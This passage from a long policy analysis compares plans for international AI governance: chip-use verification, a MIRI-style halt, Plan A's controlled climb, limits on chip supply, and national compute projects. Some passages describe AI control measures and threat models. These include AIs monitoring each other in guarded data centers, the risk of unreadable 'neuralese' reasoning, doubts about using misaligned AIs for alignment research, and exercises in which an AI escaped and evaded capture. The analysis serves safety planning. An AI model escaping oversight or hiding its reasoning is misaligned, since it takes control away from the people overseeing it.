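Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chips could eventually verify their use with the smallest margin of error. Many chips already check at startup that their software is genuine, and some can encrypt data while they process it. With further development, a chip could keep a signed log of the programs it ran. But Baker and colleagues also see severe problems with this method. Chinese officials would have to trust that an American designer had hidden nothing in its chips, and American officials would have to trust Huawei's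 chips in the same way. If the chips in use turned out to be insecure, governments might have to replace them. A feature that can report on a chip may also be able to disable it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement.

The last three of their six layers rely on people. Governments could protect and reward employees who report violations, interview staff, and use their intelligence agencies as they do already. None of this requires new technology. A secret training run of any size needs engineers, each a possible informant, but how much this helps depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. Speaking up is much riskier in a police state than in a country with independent courts. Interviews add little if staff can lie convincingly, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors.

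Their six layers are largely independent, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to get past all those in use. They are at very different stages:

| Layer | What exists in late 2026 | What Baker and colleagues want developed |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chips | Basic security features in current chips | Open, well-tested designs that leading chipmakers adopt |
| Network taps | Commercial parts and early pilots | A way to show from traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
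| Power and other sensors | Laboratory recordings and classifiers | Purpose-built sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, better estimates of the power a job should use |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to set up | Better protection from state suppression |
| Interviews | Ready to set up | No technical step listed |
| National intelligence | Already at work | No technical step listed |

### What each plan depends on

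MIRI's agreement begins with inspectors at the declared sites. Scher and colleagues also list cameras, owners' declarations, re-runs of declared work, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Features in the chips would follow as they become trustworthy. The agreement lets its technical staff choose and change the methods, and restrict how fast chips exchange data. Starting with inspectors and adding chip features later makes sense for a treaty that governments might sign in a hurry, but it is intrusive because a foreign official would be in the building from the first week.

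Plan A relies more heavily on equipment. Alexander describes auditors who mainly guard the monitoring devices, which let each side follow the other's work remotely. The plan also leaves owners with less to hide. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo explains that AI projects would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stayed private. A company that had already published its training methods would have less to fear from an inspector. Convincing companies and both governments to accept that openness is a large, separate problem.

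Aguirre's plan depends most on features inside the chips, since his large clusters stop working when their remote governor withholds permission. This layer is the furthest of the six from use between rivals, although he could start with clusters whose owners have no reason to resist. ControlAI's regulator would rely on licence holders' own records, backed by criminal penalties. That could work within a country, but the international half of ControlAI's plan would need much the same equipment as MIRI's.

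### Costs and readiness

Alexander reported in July 2026 that the technology in Plan A's verification supplement would take one to two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that later costs would be perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

Independent figures are roughly in line with this. Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01% of its price, because little data passes there. Taps on the much busier cables inside would cost 0.2 to 1.5%, and they would sample the traffic instead of recording all of it. The estimate of single-digit billions for the existing stock looks optimistic, though. *AI 2040* puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. At $10,000 each, about a third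 of the 2025 price, they would be worth $2 trillion. Between 0.1 and 1% of that is $2 billion to $20 billion, so single-digit billions would cover only the lower half of the range. Even $20 billion is small compared with the value of the chips, so cost is unlikely to stop a deal.

The verification system's readiness is more doubtful. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, a newsletter writer critical of Plan A, the plan concedes that many essential systems do not exist yet. Core work on physical inspection, preventing information leaks through the equipment, the reliability of reports and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is behind schedule. Friedman points out that the plan's scenario nevertheless goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

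These concessions are consistent with the estimate of one to two years, which assumes the work is properly funded. Kokotajlo expects a president to face the decision in 2028 or 2029, so a program that began now could finish in time if nothing went badly wrong, but one that began when the president asked for it would be too late. Working from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Harack (2025) reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finding that with serious effort governments could, within a few years, verify what data centers do by installing specialized devices on site.

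Several groups have started building tools for these checks. Amodo Design has a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted servers with monitoring devices inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, paid to attack the system, has authority over the tests and publishes the results even when they are bad. Lucid's project matters more for a treaty, because a device that works in a friendly laboratory may not work against a government. An early version of the Secure Gateway Device paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), estimates that developing a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

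*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses recordings of the electric current that H200 chips draw during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The recordings include training at a site that has declared only inference, which makes them a better test than data from users who declare their work truthfully.

One proposed safeguard is to have the owner provably erase a rack's memory at intervals, so that nothing unapproved accumulates there. In a discouraging initial test by Amodo Design, erasing one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Engineers think they could do much better by moving the storage drives out of the racks. Tapping the copper cables inside a rack would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips, and Cankaya expects it to be at least a year before anyone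 could manufacture the taps.

Little funding is available. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million in total for prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures and attempts to break them. IFP wants the US government's AI testing center to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes. It also wants prize competitions paid for by philanthropists and research programs at the defense agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

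In July 2025, Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, reported a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that governments could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research and manufacturing advance substantially. The pilots since then are too small to change that conclusion. A deal signed this winter would have to rely on inspectors, informants, intelligence agencies and limits on cables.

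Friedman also objects to the word "trustless", which Plan A's supporters use for a deal that neither side could cheat on. Governments would still have to trust the devices, the inspectors, the first declarations of how many chips exist, the rules for classifying work and whoever settles disputes. He is right that the word is too strong. Good design can reduce how much trust is needed, for instance by letting each side take apart the other's devices and watch what they transmit, but it can't produce a neutral judge when the two sides disagree about an odd sensor reading.

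### Switching chips off

Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, owners must power down their chips whenever the technical staff conclude that the available methods can't show the chips are free of forbidden work. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that the chips stay off.

Checking that chips are switched off is easy. A chip without power can't compute, so inspectors don't have to distinguish training from inference or see anything secret. They need to disconnect and seal the power supply and visit often enough to notice a change, which governments could do with equipment they already have. The rule also means that a country can't benefit from obstruction, because an owner who refuses a monitoring device would lose the use of its chips. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as they do under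 nuclear agreements.

Leaving chips idle means losing the work they would have done. At 2025 prices, the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. If they stay useful for five years, each idle year wastes about $600 million and saves the owner only about $50 million in electricity. For a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the same price, the waste would be about $120 billion a year. Customers would lose more than that, assuming they value the service at more than the hardware costs. Verification equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and this difference is the best argument for building it before there is a deal to use it on.

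A general shutdown would also break the promise that makes MIRI's halt tolerable, that people can keep the AI they have. The chatbots and coding agents that businesses use run in the large data centers that would be shut down. People could still run smaller models on their own computers or on the clusters of up to 16 chips that the agreement does not restrict, but hospitals, software companies and government offices that had rebuilt their work around the larger models would lose them at short notice. Few governments would keep up the shutdown for the one or two years that developing the equipment might take.

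Switching off some of the chips is more realistic. Governments could first shut down the sites best suited to training, whose racks have the fastest connections, and leave smaller or slower ones running under inspectors. They could then let each large site restart once its cables and devices had passed inspection, which would give owners a strong reason to install them quickly. But Chinese companies own only a small share of the leading AI chips, so if both countries turned off the same fraction, American owners would lose far more. The American government would then be under more pressure than the Chinese government to accept a weaker check so that its data centers could run again.

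## Choosing between a halt, a controlled climb and a cut in chip supply

Governments that can count chips and check their use still have to decide how much AI progress to allow. Scher and colleagues would stop it, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project would let it continue, mostly by building more data centers, at a pace that the US and China set together. Others accept much of the same argument but would restrict the chips, by limiting new supply or closing the factories. The choice depends mostly on how long a deal between rivals can last and how much time researchers need to learn to align AI.

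### The halt

MIRI's halt would allow existing models, small training runs and specialized systems such as self-driving cars to keep running. It has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in their field and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Before then, governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project ready to develop AI cautiously. Leaders could add other conditions, for instance about mass unemployment.

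The alignment condition will be hard to meet while the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, which the halt forbids. Researchers could work on today's models for 20 years and still not know whether their methods would succeed with more capable ones. Someone would eventually have to train one to find out, so the last years of a halt would probably resemble a controlled climb.

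Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and an agreement designed to last for decades can end early if the problem turns out to be easy. They also reject waiting until AI is closer to being dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, and every year of delay adds chips to find and makes secret government data centers more likely.

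*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, aims for defenses that prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, whereas MIRI sets conditions for judging whether the danger has passed. ControlAI's plan would also stop less AI development, because its licensing rules leave room for larger models than today's, so progress could continue for some time.

### The controlled climb

Plan A also starts with a worldwide stop to new training while the US and China negotiate. In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise by the same amount at the same time. The world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. According to 80,000 Hours, the world economy in the story grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and countries later agree to limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute permits.

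In the mid-2030s, the parties stop raising the ceiling when AI is about as good as the top human experts. The authors think AI at that level could transform the economy but would still be weak enough to control even if misaligned. Under the precautions Alexander describes, the AIs would run in guarded data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander does not expect these measures to work on a superintelligence.

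During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. He thinks a billion honest AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve it in a few years.

The story has superintelligence arriving in 2040, but the date isn't a deadline. Before superintelligence is built, governments that have become certain their AIs are aligned give them the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. Those AIs would then help decide when superintelligence was safe, and Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it. Alexander also mentions about ten years of alignment research after the pause begins, although only about five pass in the story.

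This exit depends heavily on advice from AIs that may not be trustworthy. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level AIs will be aligned, or that people could get reliable alignment research out of misaligned ones. They call automating the research an irresponsible gamble, though they grant that it might work if developers were far more careful than they are now.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, which is higher than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives. Scher and colleagues give no figure for the risk under their own agreement, but they concede that a covert project might build superintelligence during the halt, and that leaders who feared this might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence first.

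### Why the climb relies on chips

Under Plan A, governments would try to get most of the improvement in AI from extra compute and little of it from better algorithms.

Both sides prefer capability gains to come from compute, partly because these are easier to anticipate. A much larger training run needs more chips in a declared site, so each side knows roughly how large the other's next run could be before it starts. By contrast, a few researchers may find a better algorithm without any new building.

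Kokotajlo also thinks larger versions of a familiar design are easier to keep safe than new designs. He suspects that much of the risk of misalignment comes from changes in how AI works. If developers keep a design and make it bigger, the methods that controlled the last model will probably work on the next one, but they could fail on a new design.

Having plenty of chips also makes it easier to use safety methods that need more compute. Suppose researchers find a method of alignment that works well but takes ten times as much compute. If the stock of chips is growing tenfold every year or two, developers can make up the difference by waiting that long, but if the stock is fixed, they can run only a tenth as much AI. Kokotajlo's example is the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. Developers may be tempted to replace it with "neuralese",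 internal reasoning that people can't read, because it would be more efficient. With enough chips, they could keep the readable version.

If something goes wrong, governments can shut down or destroy the extra chips, but they can't make researchers forget an algorithm.

Holding algorithms back would be difficult, however. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario imagines an Indian company publishing a paper, apparently with the Indian regulator's approval, about a training dataset that makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, and they complain that the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did. The American AI safety institute is short of staff and busy with other complaints. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, European and American companies seem to have copied something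 similar, and nobody presses India for the missing details. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and is far more confident that they could control factories and machines.

### The chips left over if the deal fails

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, worries that if the deal collapsed, the new chips would speed up the intelligence explosion Plan A is meant to prevent. In such an explosion, AIs take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes this about five times as fast. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so an explosion would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks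 in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The 2040 figure is probably too high. A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that compute isn't the only input to research, and that some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available. But an explosion that took a month instead of a year would still leave governments little time to respond.

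Breakout time, which is how long a defector would need to build a dangerous system after it stopped complying, would be very short during the mid-2030s pause. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes a passage from the scenario in which AI, with no deal to slow it, goes from top-expert level to superintelligence in two months. If Davidson's factor of 25 applied to that period, two months would become two or three days.

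The AI Futures Project proposes giving each side the means to destroy the other's new data centers if the deal fails. Larsen argues that building these data centers makes sense only if each side can reliably destroy the other's, inspectors can verify what chips are doing, and covert projects are a serious enough threat that the declared ones must advance quickly. Destruction and verification have to work throughout the 2030s, against governments that may have expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses.

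### Limiting new chips

The alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the scenario, calls this Plan A*. It would keep most of Plan A but leave out the huge program of data center construction. The commenter expects heavy limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress too, and thinks that in many cases the limits alone would provide 15 to 30 more years. The commenter doesn't explain how they reached that figure.

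*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives some support for the idea. The length of the tasks that AI can complete and the amount of compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew at half its usual rate, task length would take about fourteen months to double instead of about seven.

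But their model rules out a software-only explosion, in which AIs keep improving algorithms without more chips. Plan A is meant to prevent such an explosion. If one is possible, limits on chips might delay the danger by much less than 15 years, and the world would then face it with fewer chips for safety work. Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, warns that better algorithms could also let developers build dangerous AI with too little compute for governments to monitor.

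Davidson's version is more cautious. He would ban new data centers and chip factories, and let the parties raise capabilities slowly through software. He concedes that software progress is probably more dangerous than compute progress, because it leads sooner to designs like neuralese and because covert projects can copy it. Better security would reduce the risk from copying, and so would favoring algorithms that work only at large scale or run badly on other projects' hardware. He isn't sure which route is safer, but leans toward starting with software. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such a plan.

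### Taking the chip industry apart

A halt leaves many chips in place. Scher and colleagues admit that this could make breakout time too short, meaning that a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. They accept the risk mainly so that people can keep using existing AI, and they think strong verification and a will to enforce the agreement would be enough. They estimate that if governments instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

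Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and a defector would also have to catch up on research. But the computation itself would hardly delay a defector that had the chips. The owner of Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, in about three weeks. The delay would also shrink as the stock of chips grew. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would be nearly 400 times as large after five years, so a halt would need to limit chip production to keep even its initial breakout time.

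Plan S has several versions. In the one the scenario favors, governments first stop making frontier AI more capable, then spend several years planning a safe way to resume. A commenter on the announcement proposes a much more drastic version, in which the US, its allies and China would destroy many existing chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and would break up the teams that know how to build them. The commenter thinks rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed deal.

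The losses would be very large. The same commenter guesses that the stock market crash would be up to two or three times as large as the one at the start of Plan A, because investors would also panic at a general stop to training. Another commenter expects a bigger gap between the two crashes, because investors under Plan A could still hope for rapid growth within a few years.

One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling the industry was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but that a hidden project would matter more after a shutdown. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value in Plan A, because the declared projects are far larger and keep improving. After a shutdown, it might be the only serious AI project in the world. If it made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient during the 2030s, it could come within a few years of automating AI research.

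The proposer answers that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use and the project couldn't get new ones. Spies would also probably discover it, and governments that had blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. The proposer adds that a hidden AI would have no robot factories or large data centers to take over, while in Plan A it would have plenty. The point about worn-out chips is strong if it's right, though a project could stockpile spares or run its chips more gently. The point about bombing is weaker because it assumes governments would still be as frightened of AI after ten quiet years.

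### Whether a long halt ends in a worse race

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the scenario as arguing that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The scenario argues that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that it would be better for progress to resume under good conditions than in a chaotic race. Alexander points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the US and Russia, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. He adds that cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let a university lab build dangerous AI, after which no deal could be verified. Meanwhile, people would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help with.

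The START example doesn't fit the claim very well, since treaties that lasted about 30 years suggest a halt could last ControlAI's 20 years. The Iran deal counts against Plan A too, since Plan A needs a US–Chinese deal to last through the 2030s. That deal also has to survive changes of US president and, during the pause, the temptation to build superintelligence when it is perhaps two months away.

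If a halt failed in 2036, companies would resume from roughly today's models, and governments would probably have some years before superintelligence. If Plan A failed in 2036 and the new data centers survived, several countries would have expert-level AI and hundreds of times more compute, and superintelligence would be days or weeks away. But under Plan A, researchers would have spent years studying AI close to the dangerous level. The claim that a halt ends in a worse race is convincing only if researchers would learn a great deal about alignment in those years.

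One commenter on the announcement would use a halt to raise human intelligence, perhaps by genetic means, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years, even if everything went extremely quickly. The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry expects the world to become more democratic and peaceful by itself, as Europe has since 1926. This view is optimistic, because that period included the Second World War.

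A controlled climb might make agreements more durable. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a passage in which reliable lie detection for people makes international deals much harder to cheat on. But researchers could try to build lie detectors during a halt too.

Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable, but that nobody, including people in Washington, knows what will be politically possible in a few years. His team has run about 100 role-playing exercises, most of them starting just before AI research is automated. In three or four, governments shut down AI after a system escaped and evaded capture, while the US or China kept a small secret project going. The players were improvising, but the exercises suggest that a halt could begin as an emergency measure before anyone had chosen between these plans.

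### What each plan stands to lose

| Option | World's stock of chips | What stays legal | What ends the regime | Loss if its view of alignment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Stays, under monitoring; yearly production may be limited | Existing models, small training runs, specialized AI | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse, a monitored global project | If alignment is easy, decades of benefits |
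| Plan A | Grows about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040 | Training under a shared ceiling; use of expert-level AI | Confidence in alignment; 2040 in the story | If alignment is hard, an open-ended pause close to superintelligence |
| Plan A* | Grows slowly | Better algorithms and training on limited chips | No stated condition; 15 to 30 years gained | If new designs defeat alignment methods, no way to withdraw them |
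| Plan S with the chip industry dismantled | Shrinks as chips are destroyed or wear out | Little or no frontier AI | No agreed condition; 10 to 20 years to rebuild | If alignment is easy, a longer loss of benefits and no quick way back |

If MIRI is wrong about alignment, a halt would needlessly delay cures and wealth, and some people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to treat. Everyone could die if the AI Futures Project is wrong, and that greater risk favors a halt unless the halt is likely to collapse into a race.

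Mowshowitz reports that the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. If that's true, a halt would be a worse mistake than a controlled climb, because it would stop useful progress that carried little risk. In a climb, governments could raise the limit as fast as companies approached it, though they would still have paid for the inspections.

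Governments could put off the choice between a halt and a controlled climb, because both begin by stopping new training and the two-step Plan S allows years to decide what comes next. They would have to decide about chips sooner, because factories would keep producing them while training was stopped. This is Davidson's main argument for limiting hardware first. Governments can build more data centers later if they need them, but if they build first and then find that they can't verify or destroy them reliably, they will have to persuade the owners to give up some of the most valuable property in the world.

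## Concentrating compute in a national or joint project

Under a halt or a controlled climb, current owners keep using most chips, subject to inspection. Some planners would go further and concentrate the chips in a single project that builds the most advanced AI, while everyone else builds weaker systems or none. In a national project, one government merges the leading companies' compute to get ahead of its rivals. In a joint project, several governments share a laboratory so that they do not have to race each other.

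### The American version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, once officials grasped how much military power was at stake. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting what will happen, but he also calls the project the only sane option.

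Aschenbrenner argues that pooling compute would give the project a lead, and therefore time to slow down. If safety tests came back ambiguous, a project far ahead of China could put off its next training run for three months. Competing companies would have to agree on such a delay, and any company that refused would gain from it. He also doubts that a private company could keep Chinese spies from copying its models. If it couldn't, American chips would be training AI for China too.

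He would bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, much as Britain and the US pooled their nuclear research during the Second World War. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China. The top recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary*, sent to Congress that November, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the Commission also asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. This would pay companies to build faster, which falls well short of merging them.

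*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how two governments might pool their chips. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and acts first, in 2026. Its leading researchers join a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent, next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the site. Concentration makes the site secure enough to withstand American cyberattacks, but China is still short of chips, and DeepCent advances at half the speed of its American rival.

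The American government waits longer. In one of the story's two endings, the president shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. Most of their compute goes to OpenBrain, the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain needs the chips because it has just replaced its best model with a less capable one that people can monitor more easily, and DeepCent is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this ending. Three of them later proposed a deal with China in *AI 2040*, with a merged American project as their second choice, Plan B.

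### What governments have done since

American officials quickly adopted the Manhattan Project comparison. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November, President Trump started the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform. He compared it with the Manhattan Project in his order, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science, and private companies keep their chips.

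By mid-2026, the discussion in Washington had moved to ownership. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes reports that senior officials had held early talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about federal stakes or profit sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. Neither idea would create a national project, because the companies could still race one another with separate chips. At the end of October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* was still urging the government to take the companies over.

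China has announced a larger plan, though it isn't clearly an AGI project either. According to tokenfeed's *China plans 295b AI network that politely declines Nvidia*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, the $295 billion plan would join the country's scattered data centers into one national network by 2028, treating computing as infrastructure like water and power. The network could make it easier for Beijing to assign chips to one developer later, but the links between distant cities would be too slow for it to work as a single training cluster.

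Neither the US nor China appears to have merged its leading developers' compute as of late 2026. The evidence is stronger for the US, where the companies still compete in public, than for China, where the government could direct chips to a favored company without announcing it.

### What 27 million chips could do

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that an American project could manage by the end of 2027, without recommending or predicting such a project. They defined the project as a government program that pools private compute and spends about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. Those shares were 0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

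Berg and Ho made the estimate in two ways. Three years of spending at Apollo's level would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. They also projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and supposed that one project got most of the chips, which came to about 27 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

27,000,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 = 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP

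Berg and Ho give this as roughly 3 × 10^29 in one place and 2 × 10^29 in another. The multiplication also assumes that every chip runs at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the rate they use in their spending estimate, the total falls to 9 × 10^28. Counting 8-bit operations raises it to 1.9 × 10^29.

A run of that size would be enormous by present standards. Epoch AI put the largest runs of late 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the lowest figure is nearly 200 times larger, and Berg and Ho's headline figure is 400 times larger. The same chips could repeat any existing training run within a day:

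| Training run or cap | FLOP | Time on 27 million H100e at 40% speed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap | 10^24 | 1.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 30 minutes |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 2.6 hours |
| Grok 3, the largest run when Berg and Ho wrote | 4 × 10^26 | 10 hours |
| Largest runs of late 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 13 hours |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 | 26 hours |

Berg and Ho think a project could bring compute forward by about two years. They attribute about one of those years to pooling the compute companies already have, which would give the largest developer four or five times as much. Their estimate for pooling may be too high. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expected the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and the two or three largest developers to have 15 to 20 million each. If so, a project with 27 million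 chips would have less than twice as many as one of those companies would have had anyway, and its main effect would be to remove that company's American competitors.

Even that effect would depend on what happened to the chips outside the project, which by Dean's figures would be almost three quarters of the world's stock. A company left with 100,000 H100 chips, running at half speed, could repeat the training of most of this year's Claude models in under a month each. A government that wanted its project to be the only source of frontier AI would need to cap everyone else's training.

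Power may be a harder limit than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. An ordinary H100 server uses about 1,275 watts per chip, which would bring the total to 34 gigawatts. Berg and Ho expect newer chips to need roughly half as much for the same computing, add 10% for cooling and other overhead, and multiply by 40% because the chips aren't fully used. That last step is doubtful because a chip that delivers 40% of its rated speed is often waiting for data while still drawing most of its power. Without the step, the total is about 18 gigawatts, nearly as much as all 96 data centers that Epoch AI tracks. Dean's figure of 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027 gives about 15 gigawatts.

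Berg and Ho would get 7.4 gigawatts from the 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants that companies already plan to switch on in 2027, and use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. That power would cover only about half of the higher estimates.

Berg and Ho also warn that developers usually need months of smaller experiments before attempting a much larger run, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. The schedule is now also a problem, because a project that began this winter would need a site 25 times as large as Colossus 2 within about a year, or a way to train one model across many sites.

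### Securing the project

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI report on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who visited data centers with them. They conclude that the US couldn't build a secure project with what it has now. American data centers depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, some of which could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage. Moving those supply chains to the US would take years.

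The unredacted version of the Harrises' report circulated in the White House, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. One attack it describes would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Repairs could take that long because many parts are made in China and have waiting lists of several years. Chinese officials could also delay shipments of spares if they thought the US was close to superintelligence. The public version leaves out how the attack works, so outside engineers can't check the estimate. If it is right, a single successful attack could erase a quarter to half of the two years that Berg and Ho expect a national project to gain.

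The Harrises found the developers' own security just as weak. They report that attackers stole intellectual property from a top American company's data center. A former OpenAI researcher also told them that the company went months without fixing a flaw that would have let thieves take model weights. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appear outdated. The Harrises also worry about insiders, and note that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. A project that excluded them would be safer from some spies but would lose much of its talent.

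The Harrises neither back nor oppose a national project. If there is one, they want a new data center with security designed in from the start, because many existing sites can't be refitted. This conflicts with Berg and Ho's timetable, which depends on chips, buildings and power plants that companies have already ordered. Officials in a hurry would probably take over existing sites, which still contain Chinese parts.

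Security against outsiders does nothing about a project that builds something it can't control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safeguards for an American project, based partly on interviews with experts:

- Staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership quickly, with protection for dissenters.
- Either technical staff or leaders can pause the work.
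- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects new training runs.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
- A geopolitics division follows rival projects and prepares for crises.
- A verification project develops ways to check compliance with a future international agreement.
- A plan for automated research limits what AIs may do without approval.

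Under the first safeguard, staff would report at regular intervals, and would also test the model and report whenever its effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the factors from 2025 company policies, in which OpenAI called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A national project would pass these thresholds quickly. The increase from the largest runs of late 2025 to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP includes eight doublings but only three sixfold increases, before counting any improvement in algorithms. If the project made that jump in one run, staff would have to test the model during training. Otherwise, they would test and report only after the run ended.

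The verification project would develop tools such as chips with built-in controls, and share the work with other countries where possible. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to be able to abandon the race if alignment turns out to be too hard. The verification work would make that easier by giving them something to offer China besides a promise to stop.

She also notes that the government might not need to ban private training runs. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of supplies needed for national defense. A project that bought up the necessary chips could leave too few for anyone else's frontier run, although lawyers disagree about whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts. But a hundred thousand chips might be enough to train a strong model, so some private runs could still go ahead.

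### The joint version

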